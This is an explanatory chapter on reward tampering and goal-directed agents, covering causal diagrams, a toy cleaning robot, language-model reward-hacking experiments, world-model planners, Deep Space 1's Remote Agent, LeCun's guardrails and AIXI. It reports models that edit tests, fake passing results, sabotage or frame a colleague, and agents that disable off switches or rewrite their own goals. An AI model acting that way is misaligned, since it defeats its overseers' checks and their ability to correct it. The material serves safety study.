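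In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, o3 became more sensitive to the grader's preferences as training went on. The 2022 argument is therefore best read as conditional. It gives good reason to fear a long-horizon reward maximiser that can reach its own reward channel, but whether training produces one has to be tested, and the answer may differ between models.

### Tracing tampering through a causal diagram

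Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse tampering. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards and circles represent everything else, while solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent does not necessarily have that goal.

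Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the next state of the world, Θ₂ the reward function in place at that point and R₂ the reward. Designers want the agent to influence its reward through the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. If the agent can alter its reward function, it can also influence its reward through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which is reward tampering.

In one example of reward tampering, an agent in a grid world should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and the user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. The best policy for a standard reinforcement learner is to use the tiles to make both objects rewarding and then collect both.

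The proposed remedy is to judge every plan by the current reward function, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step k, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps t, whereas a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Replacing the reward function later with one that gives higher rewards therefore no longer improves a plan's score.

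Whether the agent accepts a correction to its reward function depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it expects a corrected function to change what it does later, it has a reason to protect its current one, so in the grid world it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it will follow its current function throughout, it has no reason to interfere, so it passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. This result assumes that the reward function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions.

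The remedy doesn't stop the cleaning robot from covering its sensor, because covering it corrupts the reward function's input, not the function itself. The current reward function gives 1 for each "clean" reading, so covering the sensor still earns 9 in ten steps.

To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues consider basing reward on the agent's belief about the world, an idea from Bill Hibbard. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is the probability it assigns to the floor being clean. Cleaning with the sensor open still earns 0.8 per step on average. If the sensor is covered, its reading carries no information, so after cleaning the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the floor being clean. Over n steps, covering the sensor and then cleaning therefore earns 0.8(n − 1), which is always less than the 0.8n earned by leaving it open and cleaning.

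The calculation depends on a correct world model. A robot whose model treats readings from a covered sensor as accurate will become certain that the floor is clean, so it can again earn reward by covering the sensor. The reward program must also be able to read the robot's belief, which is difficult when the belief is a pattern of activity in a neural network. Cohen objects that the method needs a perfect hand-written world model, which nobody can supply for the real world. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model, but someone must then check that the learned model distinguishes a clean floor from a "clean" reading.

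Neither remedy prevents ordinary reward hacking. A robot rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects will spill dirt to collect it again, even if it judges its plans by its current reward function and has perfectly accurate beliefs.

### Experiments on language models

Africa and Ting tested tampering in its simplest form by letting language models set their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and the grade was its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but an external score determined the reward. In the control condition, it gave no grades.

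On summaries, the self-rewarding Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92. Much of that gap was ordinary overconfidence, since models whose grades did not affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. The extra inflation is tampering, because the grade is the measurement that sets the reward. This tampering took no ingenuity, as the researchers gave the models direct control of the reward and training strengthened the choice of high grades.

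Language models can also learn to corrupt a measurement that they don't officially control. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in the company's production coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic told the models about possible hacks before reinforcement learning began, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents. The hacks included ending the program before the tests could fail and altering the test software to report a pass. Both are tampering because the model interferes with the check itself.

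According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's models included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Three measures reduced it: preventing the hacks, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents hacking as acceptable.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also told them not to use them. When only the invented documents described the hacks, two of the four learned to hack. In those runs, the rate of misaligned behaviour averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across six tests. Most of the misaligned behaviour came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague, and the rate on that test reached 65% in one run. In two of the four models, training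 on the documents had already raised the average rate before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't account for all of the misaligned behaviour.

Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents and found almost no misalignment beyond the hacking itself. Their models produced both kinds of hack. Returning a memorised answer to pass a test is ordinary hacking, because the test still runs as written. GPT-OSS also learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success, which is tampering. The three studies suggest that reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks readily produces hacking, but whether it spreads to other misconduct depends on the model and on what it has already learned about hacking.

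An agent can also start hacking without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as an agent. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade special treatment of test cases and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

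When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it.

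Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

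In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not always continue, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

The typical cheat in Vaid's experiments was code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. This is reward hacking, although the definition of cheating also covers editing the test file, which would be tampering. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, or may simply see in the record a method that works. The model went from cheating in a few per cent of cases to cheating in nearly all of them with no change to its weights, so testing it alone would have missed most of the problem.

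## Planning towards goals with a model of the world

A planner works out a course of action before it acts. It needs no reward signal while it runs, so it has none to tamper with. But its goal can still be specified incorrectly, and its model of the world can be wrong.

### A planning problem solved by hand

A classical planning problem has three parts:

- The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start.
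- The goal condition lists the facts that must hold at the end.
- Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

In classical planning, the planner knows the initial state and every action has one certain effect, so it can choose the whole sequence of actions in advance.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two steps left, with its sensor open and its off switch working. The floor gets dirty again at the start of each step.

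| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | The floor is clean |
| Cover | The sensor is open | The floor stays dirty; the sensor reads "clean" from the next step on |
| Disable | The off switch works | The floor stays dirty; the off switch no longer works |

Three actions over two steps make nine sequences, but the preconditions rule out covering twice and disabling twice, which leaves seven. Classical planning has no way to express that cleaning works only 80% of the time. If the designer simply writes its effect as "the floor is clean", cleaning on the last step achieves the goal whether the goal mentions the floor or the sensor. Probabilistic planning can include the 0.8, with these results after the second step:

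| First action | Second action | Chance that the sensor reads "clean" | Chance that the floor is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disable | Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover | Clean | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cover | Disable | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | Cover | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Disable | 0 | 0 |
| Disable | Cover | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the goal is for the sensor to read "clean" after the last step, and the planner may return only plans that are certain to succeed. Both plans that qualify begin by covering the sensor, and one of them never cleans. The more accurate model leads to a worse plan here because it includes the advantage of covering the sensor, which the simplified model left out.

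If the goal is a clean floor, covering the sensor doesn't help achieve it. No plan is certain to succeed, so a planner that requires certainty returns nothing. A planner that maximizes the probability of success finds three plans tied at 0.8, one of which starts by disabling the off switch. The goal concerns only the floor's final state, so disabling the switch doesn't change that plan's score. Adding "the off switch works" to the goal rules out that plan.

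Three actions give 59,049 possible sequences over ten steps, but only 111 satisfy the preconditions. With 20 actions and 20 steps, there are about 10²⁶ sequences, so practical planners use rules of thumb to choose which to examine.

### Replanning, tree search and learned models

Model predictive control, or MPC, copes with uncertainty by planning again at every step:

1. Use the model to predict the results of many action sequences over a fixed number of steps.
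2. Choose the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Carry out only its first action.
4. Observe what happened and start again.

If the robot fails to clean the floor, the next plan starts with the floor still dirty. How far ahead the planner looks also affects safety. A robot scored on sensor readings gains from covering the sensor only if it looks more than five steps ahead, so an MPC robot that looks four steps ahead will never cover it, even in a run of a hundred steps. It will also fail to foresee any harm that takes more than four steps to occur.

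Tree search creates a branch for each possible action and each possible result. It estimates the value at the end of each branch, then works backwards to choose the first action, much as in the Bellman equation. Monte Carlo tree search reduces computation by simulating mostly the branches that have done well so far.

Both methods need a model. A programmer can write one for chess, but nobody can write down how every action changes a camera's view of a kitchen, so researchers train neural networks on recordings of actions and their results. Many of these networks predict a compressed numerical description of the next image, called a latent state, instead of the image itself. A world model doesn't show how to improve a poor sequence of actions, as *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) notes, so a separate planner has to improve it.

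The cross-entropy method is a common planner. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a version that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and does this 30 times.

Some model-based reinforcement learners practise inside a world model during training, but the finished policy acts without it. Yann LeCun (2022) describes a similar shortcut, in which a system plans its actions and then uses them as examples to train a policy. The policy is faster because it doesn't have to search for a plan. But designers have to retrain it to change its goal, unless they trained it to accept different goals.

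### What planning gives to the people in charge

A planner keeps its goal separate from its model of the world, so an owner can make a robot clean the hall instead of the kitchen by changing only the goal. A person can also read a plan before the robot carries it out, and would immediately notice one like "cover the sensor, then clean". Designers can add hard constraints, such as a rule that the off switch must work after every step. The planner then rejects any plan it predicts will break the rule, however well the plan scores otherwise.

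A planner's goals and plans are harder to check when its world model is a neural network. The goal is often an image, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of the image. Anyone can look at the image, but it's hard to tell which of its features affect this distance. The predicted future is also a list of numbers, which people can't read like a written plan. And under model predictive control (MPC), the robot carries out only the first action of each plan and then plans again, so a person who approves a plan has not approved what the robot will do two steps later.

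### Effects missing from the model

Suppose the cleaning robot gains a fourth action, wet mopping. Each use leaves the floor clean with probability 0.95, but also has a 0.05 probability of wetting an electrical outlet. The designer includes the effect on the floor in the planner's model but forgets the outlet. Under this model, the expected number of clean floors over ten steps is 9.5 with wet mopping and 8 with ordinary cleaning, so the planner chooses wet mopping every time. The probability of wetting the outlet at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

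The planner's calculation leaves out this risk. Reading the plan would do little to reveal it, since the plan lists ten rounds of mopping and predicts a clean floor.

The designer has to correct both the model and the goal. If the model includes the outlet but the goal doesn't, the planner predicts the damage and mops anyway. If the designer forbids any plan with more than a 1% chance of a wet outlet but leaves the outlet out of the model, every plan passes because the planner predicts a chance of zero. The robot goes back to ordinary cleaning only when both corrections are in place.

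### Search that exploits a learned model

A learned model usually has many small errors, and a planner tends to find the ones that make a bad plan look good. Suppose all the candidate plans are bad, but the model mistakenly rates 1% of them as successes. If the errors are independent, a planner has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of these plans when it examines ten candidates, and about a 95% chance when it examines 300. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same risk, in which the planner keeps returning to action sequences that the model overrates.

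Tian and colleagues measured how much damage this does. In one task, an agent used DINO-WM, a published world model, to plan a route through a door between two rooms. They ran the planner's best plan in a simulator after every round of search. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

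Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. The model's predictions were little help in spotting the failures. On the door task, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on the door task from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, because most of the bad plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model predicted wrongly. A better remedy was to use a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and to penalise plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. It also raised an MPC planner's success on the cube task from 70% to 81%, so replanning alone had not solved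 the problem.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes retraining the model instead. Its method corrects the predicted results of the planner's action sequences and trains the model on the corrected results, so that the model becomes accurate where the planner is likely to search. On a physical robot, though, finding out what those sequences do can require carrying them out, which brings back the hazards of exploration.

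A robot that hacks its reward by covering its sensor gets the reading it was aiming for, whereas a planner that exploits errors in its model fails even by its own measure. This makes the planner's failure easier to notice afterwards, but by then a dangerous plan may already have caused harm.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, a system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. Remote Agent had three main parts: a planner that produced schedules, an executive that carried them out, and a diagnosis program that worked out what had failed. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that operators told the system which goals to achieve in a given period, but not what to do at each moment.

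In March 1999, concerns about temperature led the project to add a late safety constraint that the team must not switch off the probe's camera. Their six-day test scenario switched the camera off three times, so they designed a two-day scenario in which a simulated fault kept its switch stuck on throughout and Remote Agent could never turn it off.

The flight test began on 17 May. Remote Agent generated a plan, made a new one to allow for the simulated camera fault, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. The next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop. They used low-level commands to gather information, then ended the test with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

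The cause was a timing fault between two processes that exchanged messages. One process checked whether a message had arrived and, if not, went to sleep until one did. If a message arrived between the check and the sleep, the process missed it. The other process was waiting for a reply, so both waited forever. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that the team had run the software about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug.

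Havelund, Lowry and colleagues confirm in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the fault was in the executive, not the planner, so reading the plan could not have revealed it. The same group had found a matching error in another part of the executive in 1997, but programmers wrote the faulty code after that check.

The recovery shows how useful a separate goal can be. In about ten hours overnight, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. They also wrote a patch for the bug, but the project declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. Nayak and colleagues note that managers were willing to fly new goals within days but not new code.

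During the second test, on 21 May, some supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's startup. Its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state, but the mismatch was harmless and the test achieved the remaining objectives.

Throughout the test, either ground controllers or the probe's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. A program outside Remote Agent handled the shutdown, first cutting off Remote Agent's communication with the rest of the flight software. Nayak and colleagues say this arrangement helped persuade the project to allow the test. Still, Remote Agent controlled the probe for only about 35 hours, under close supervision.

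### LeCun's guardrails

Planners increasingly learn their world models. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating safety-critical engineering, cites a 2025 demonstration in which Assran and colleagues used a model trained on video to plan the actions of real robots by model predictive control (MPC). The model was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts latent states instead of images.

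LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants to build general AI on planners of this kind. In a lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposed a system that chooses actions to minimise two sorts of cost. A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, while guardrail costs penalise dangerous states anywhere along the way. For a plan of T steps, the system minimises

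C(s_T) + Σₜ G(sₜ),

where C is the task cost, G is the total guardrail cost, and each s is a state that the world model predicts. The guardrail costs are "immutable", meaning that the system doesn't learn or change them. LeCun describes the method as identical to MPC and argues that guardrails can make AI "safe by construction", whereas language models get their safety from fine-tuning.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and has raised $1.03 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Fortune (2026) dates the company's launch to March 2026. AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". In September, its vice-president Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*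 (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

The published research is still at an early stage. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, found that JEPA models' ability to support planning "remains limited" and improved it on simple control tasks.

#### Who writes the guardrails

LeCun answered in the lecture, "We will design its goals and guardrails." He compared this to making laws and proposed finding good objectives by trial and error in isolated test systems. Communities would fine-tune models to suit their interests, but all systems would have the same guardrails. This leaves open who has the authority to choose the guardrails and what happens when communities disagree.

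The system cannot rewrite immutable guardrails, but they may still contain mistakes. People have to be able to correct these, so the guardrails can be immutable only for the system. LeCun also lists how to learn costs from observed behaviour as an unsolved problem. Learned costs could have the same errors as learned rewards, such as treating a means as an end.

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a related criticism of the 2022 version of the proposal. It accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem with the module that contains the fixed costs. This seems right, because LeCun's design usefully gives safety rules a definite place in the system but doesn't supply the rules.

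#### Whether the model predicts the harm

A guardrail acts on predicted states, so it can't penalise a harm that the model fails to predict. Suppose the guardrail's penalty for wetting the outlet is equal to ten clean floors. Wet mopping gains 0.15 clean floors per step and has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the planner avoids it. If the model puts the chance of a wet outlet at 1% instead of 5%, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 and the planner mops, even though the guardrail is exactly as its designers intended.

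JEPA models may be especially prone to this, because they are designed to leave out details that are hard to predict, some of which could matter for safety. LeCun includes planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the proposal directly. Planners with a JEPA world model had to park simulated vehicles using camera images. Hitting something, leaving the permitted area or, for a lorry with a trailer, jackknifing counted as unsafe. The tests covered 96 scenarios in each of three settings: a car, a lorry with a trailer, and a car in a realistic reconstruction of a real car park.

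One planner used a guardrail cost much like LeCun's. A network predicted how close the vehicle would come to an obstacle, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan with a predicted collision.

| Setting | Unsafe runs with a penalty | Unsafe runs with the full shield | Successful parking with a penalty | Successful parking with the full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 0% | 29.2% | 84.4% |
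| Lorry with trailer | 41.7% | 0% | 35.4% | 82.3% |
| Car, realistic images | 12.5% | 0% | 57.3% | 99.0% |

The full system replaced the penalty with a shield. It converted the model's predictions into positions on the ground and drew a margin around each one, based on the model's errors in 1,000 held-out runs. It rejected any manoeuvre that could be unsafe anywhere within the margins, and kept a plan for stopping in reserve. Without the margins, the shield let through some unsafe runs in the first two settings.

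The two planners differed in more than the shield, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a penalty with a hard rule. But when Kim and colleagues removed only the shield from their system, 34.4% of the runs with a trailer were unsafe. The shield also raised successful parking with a trailer from 60.4% to 82.3%.

Although none of the 288 runs was unsafe, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker than the observed result, giving a 95% chance that a plan is safe at the end of each 0.2-second block, provided that new situations resemble the ones used to set the margins and that the system doesn't underestimate the unsafe area.

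These guardrails also covered harms that are easy to define. A simulator could label every collision in thousands of training runs, and the researchers could calculate from a vehicle's position whether it was about to hit something. A general-purpose assistant would need guardrails against harms such as deceiving its user, which no comparable formula can detect and no simulator can reliably label.

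## Expected-utility agents and AIXI

A planner's goal condition either holds or fails, whereas an expected-utility agent assigns every outcome a number, its utility, which can also express how much better one outcome is than another. Unlike a reward, a utility doesn't have to reach the agent as a signal, so the designer need not base it on a sensor.

### What the utility theorem yields

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences can be represented by utilities, numbers that measure how much an agent values each outcome. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give a probability to each outcome. Its four axioms are the first four conditions that Bowling and colleagues place on a reward. Completeness means the agent can rank any two lotteries or rate them equal. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also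 prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that even the smallest risk of it outweighs any gain.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot likes a spotless floor best, a dusty floor less, and a broken vase least. We can find the owner's utility function by setting a spotless floor at 1 and a broken vase at 0, then asking which gamble between those two the owner likes exactly as much as a guaranteed dusty floor. If it is a gamble with a 90% chance of a spotless floor, a dusty floor has utility 0.9. Rather than leave the floor dusty, the owner should then accept a mopping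 plan with a 5% risk to the vase, which has expected utility 0.95, but refuse one with a 15% risk, which has 0.85.

The theorem places no limit on what the owner may want, and it doesn't show that any real person or machine satisfies the axioms.

### The argument from dominated choices

Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms anyway, because agents that violate them lose out. Suppose a robot would rather clean the kitchen than the hall, the hall than the bathroom, and the bathroom than the kitchen. If it pays one unit of battery for each swap to a room it prefers, three swaps bring it back to where it started with three units less. This is a money pump. The robot's strategy is dominated, which means that another available strategy is better in some respect the robot cares about and worse in none. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent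 utilities* is a well-known statement of the case. The full argument has four steps:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents won't choose dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore act as expected-utility maximisers.
4. Such agents will probably seek resources and resist shutdown, since both help with most goals.

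In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies, and the best-known theorem that does, the complete class theorem, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Justifying completeness therefore requires a separate money-pump argument, and Thornley argues that none works.

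An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one if a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

Suppose an agent holds A and strictly prefers it to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between B and either version of A. Someone offers to swap A for B, then B for A−. The agent might make both swaps and end up with A− when it could have kept A, but it doesn't have to. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would then refuse A−. This rule protects the agent from every money pump that relies on incomplete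 preferences. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

A critic replied in the comments with a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps can't have cycles like the robot's. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles doesn't make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later stated the disputed claim more precisely and proved it false in general.

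People's preferences also often have gaps. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) calls these gaps ubiquitous in ordinary life and argues for revising decision theory to allow them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that developers usually make people pick one of two answers from a language model, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. A person who picks at random will sometimes reverse the choice later, and a machine that learns from these choices and assumes complete preferences will mistake the reversal for irrationality.

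Violating the continuity axiom doesn't expose an agent to a money pump. An owner who ranks an intact vase above any amount of cleaning would pay a penny to remove even the tiniest risk to the vase. The owner isn't guaranteed a loss, though the choice may seem odd. Benavoli and colleagues want machines to have layered preferences like these, with shutdown instructions in the top layer.

The second step is easier to defend in a weak form. Training and competition do remove mistakes that harm an agent, but violating the axioms harms it only if somebody can exploit the violation. Companies survive even though their boards vote by majority, which can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

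#### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because every system fits some goal, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues pointed out. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to construct, for any policy, a utility function that the policy maximises perfectly. The function assigns 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concluded that fitting some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

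*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* similarly argues that a system that pursues things inconsistently gets less of them than it could, which creates pressure to make it more consistent.

At most, the argument seems to give a reason to expect capable systems to move towards expected-utility maximisation, but not to reach it. The fourth step also requires evidence that the utilities concern lasting outcomes in the world, such as a clean floor, and not the agent's own movements. That evidence has to come from how people build and train the system.

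### Scoring the floor instead of the reading

When designers write the utility function themselves, they can choose what it depends on. Suppose the ten-step robot's utility is the number of steps that end with a clean floor. Cleaning at every step has an expected utility of 8. Covering the sensor first and then cleaning has 7.2, because the covering step earns nothing. Covering scored 9 when the robot was rewarded for "clean" readings, but this utility function removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor. Disabling the off switch first also scores 7.2, as long as nobody would have pressed it.

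The robot can observe the floor only through its sensor, but it ranks plans by what its world model predicts, and the model predicts that fitting a cover leaves the floor dirty.

Daniel Dewey described a general design of this kind in 2011. While a reward learner tries to receive high rewards, Dewey's agent treats any reward as another observation and applies a fixed utility function to its whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues note that this function can take tampering into account because the history includes the agent's actions. For instance, a designer could count a "clean" reading only if the robot has never covered its sensor. A robot that covers its sensor on the first of ten steps would then score 0.

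That function only rules out the tricks its designer listed. If the robot can spend one step parking against a white wall, where the sensor always reads "clean", it scores 9 again without touching the cover. Scoring the floor itself removes the need for a list, but the program then has to find the floor in the robot's world model. If that model is a neural network, this is as hard as reading the robot's beliefs. Even an accurate measure of clean floors can be the wrong goal, because if people bring in the dirt, the robot may score highest by locking them out.

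Dewey also proposed letting the agent learn its utility function by assigning probabilities to several candidate functions and updating those probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to "count clean floors" and "count clean readings". Covering the sensor and then cleaning has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 8 for cleaning throughout. The robot leaves its sensor uncovered only if it gives the second candidate a probability below 44%. Someone must therefore decide what counts as evidence about the right function, and a mistake in that decision has the same effect as a mistake in the function.

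### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. It is an expected-utility agent whose utility is its total reward, and it starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) W(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where W(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Each part has a plain meaning:

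- Each a is an action. Each e is what the agent receives in return, an observation together with a reward r. The last step is m.
- Each q is a computer program that could be the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The sum in W includes every program that would output exactly e₁…eₘ in response to a₁…aₘ, so any program that contradicts the agent's experience drops out.
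- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one. This is a form of Ockham's razor.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ averages over what the agent might receive, and each max assumes that it then acts as well as possible. The arg max returns the best action to take now.

AIXI calculates backward through alternating maxima and averages, as in the Bellman equation, but over whole histories instead of states. No computer can carry out this calculation, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce an output. Researchers therefore run approximations that consider a limited set of environments.

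#### Why AIXI still tampers

AIXI would be far better informed than the cleaning robot, but it still maximises a signal. Suppose two programs fit all its observations so far. Reward depends on the state of the floor in one program and on the sensor reading in the other, which is ten bits longer. AIXI gives the longer program a probability of 1/1,025. The robot's threshold probability for testing the cover was 4/(n − 1) in a run of n steps, so AIXI would test it in any run longer than about 4,100 steps.

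*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) is a browser demonstration that uses a Bayesian stand-in for AIXI. The agent explores a small maze for a dispenser. In mazes of this kind, the dispenser gives a reward of 100 most of the time, and each move subtracts 1. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent looks six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. After that, every action gives the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

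The gain is so large that a horizon of six steps is plenty. But the agent's model already included the tile, so the demonstration shows how a reward maximiser uses such knowledge, not how it would acquire it.

AIXI's learning depends on the weights it starts with. In another experiment, Aslanides gave the agent a strong initial belief that the neighbouring squares were traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting was only 1 per step, so the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps. A bias like this makes an agent useless, though a pessimistic variant of AIXI uses milder caution for safety.

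Replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation with a utility function over the whole history gives Dewey's agent. That agent's incentive to tamper depends on the utility function.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

A good utility function helps little if the agent replaces it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 regardless of what happens.

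Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions in a model where each action can also install a new utility function or policy. Suppose the cleaning robot's utility function counts clean floors, and while cleaning on its first step, the robot can also install a new function that assigns utility 1 to everything. Suppose it would then stop cleaning, because cleaning would no longer increase its utility.

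| Agent | How it judges later steps | Score for rewriting | Score for not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 10 | 8 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its current function, foreseeing how its behaviour will change | 0.8 | 8 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent keeps its goal stable. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

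The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess player may still alter the chessboard program to make itself appear to win.

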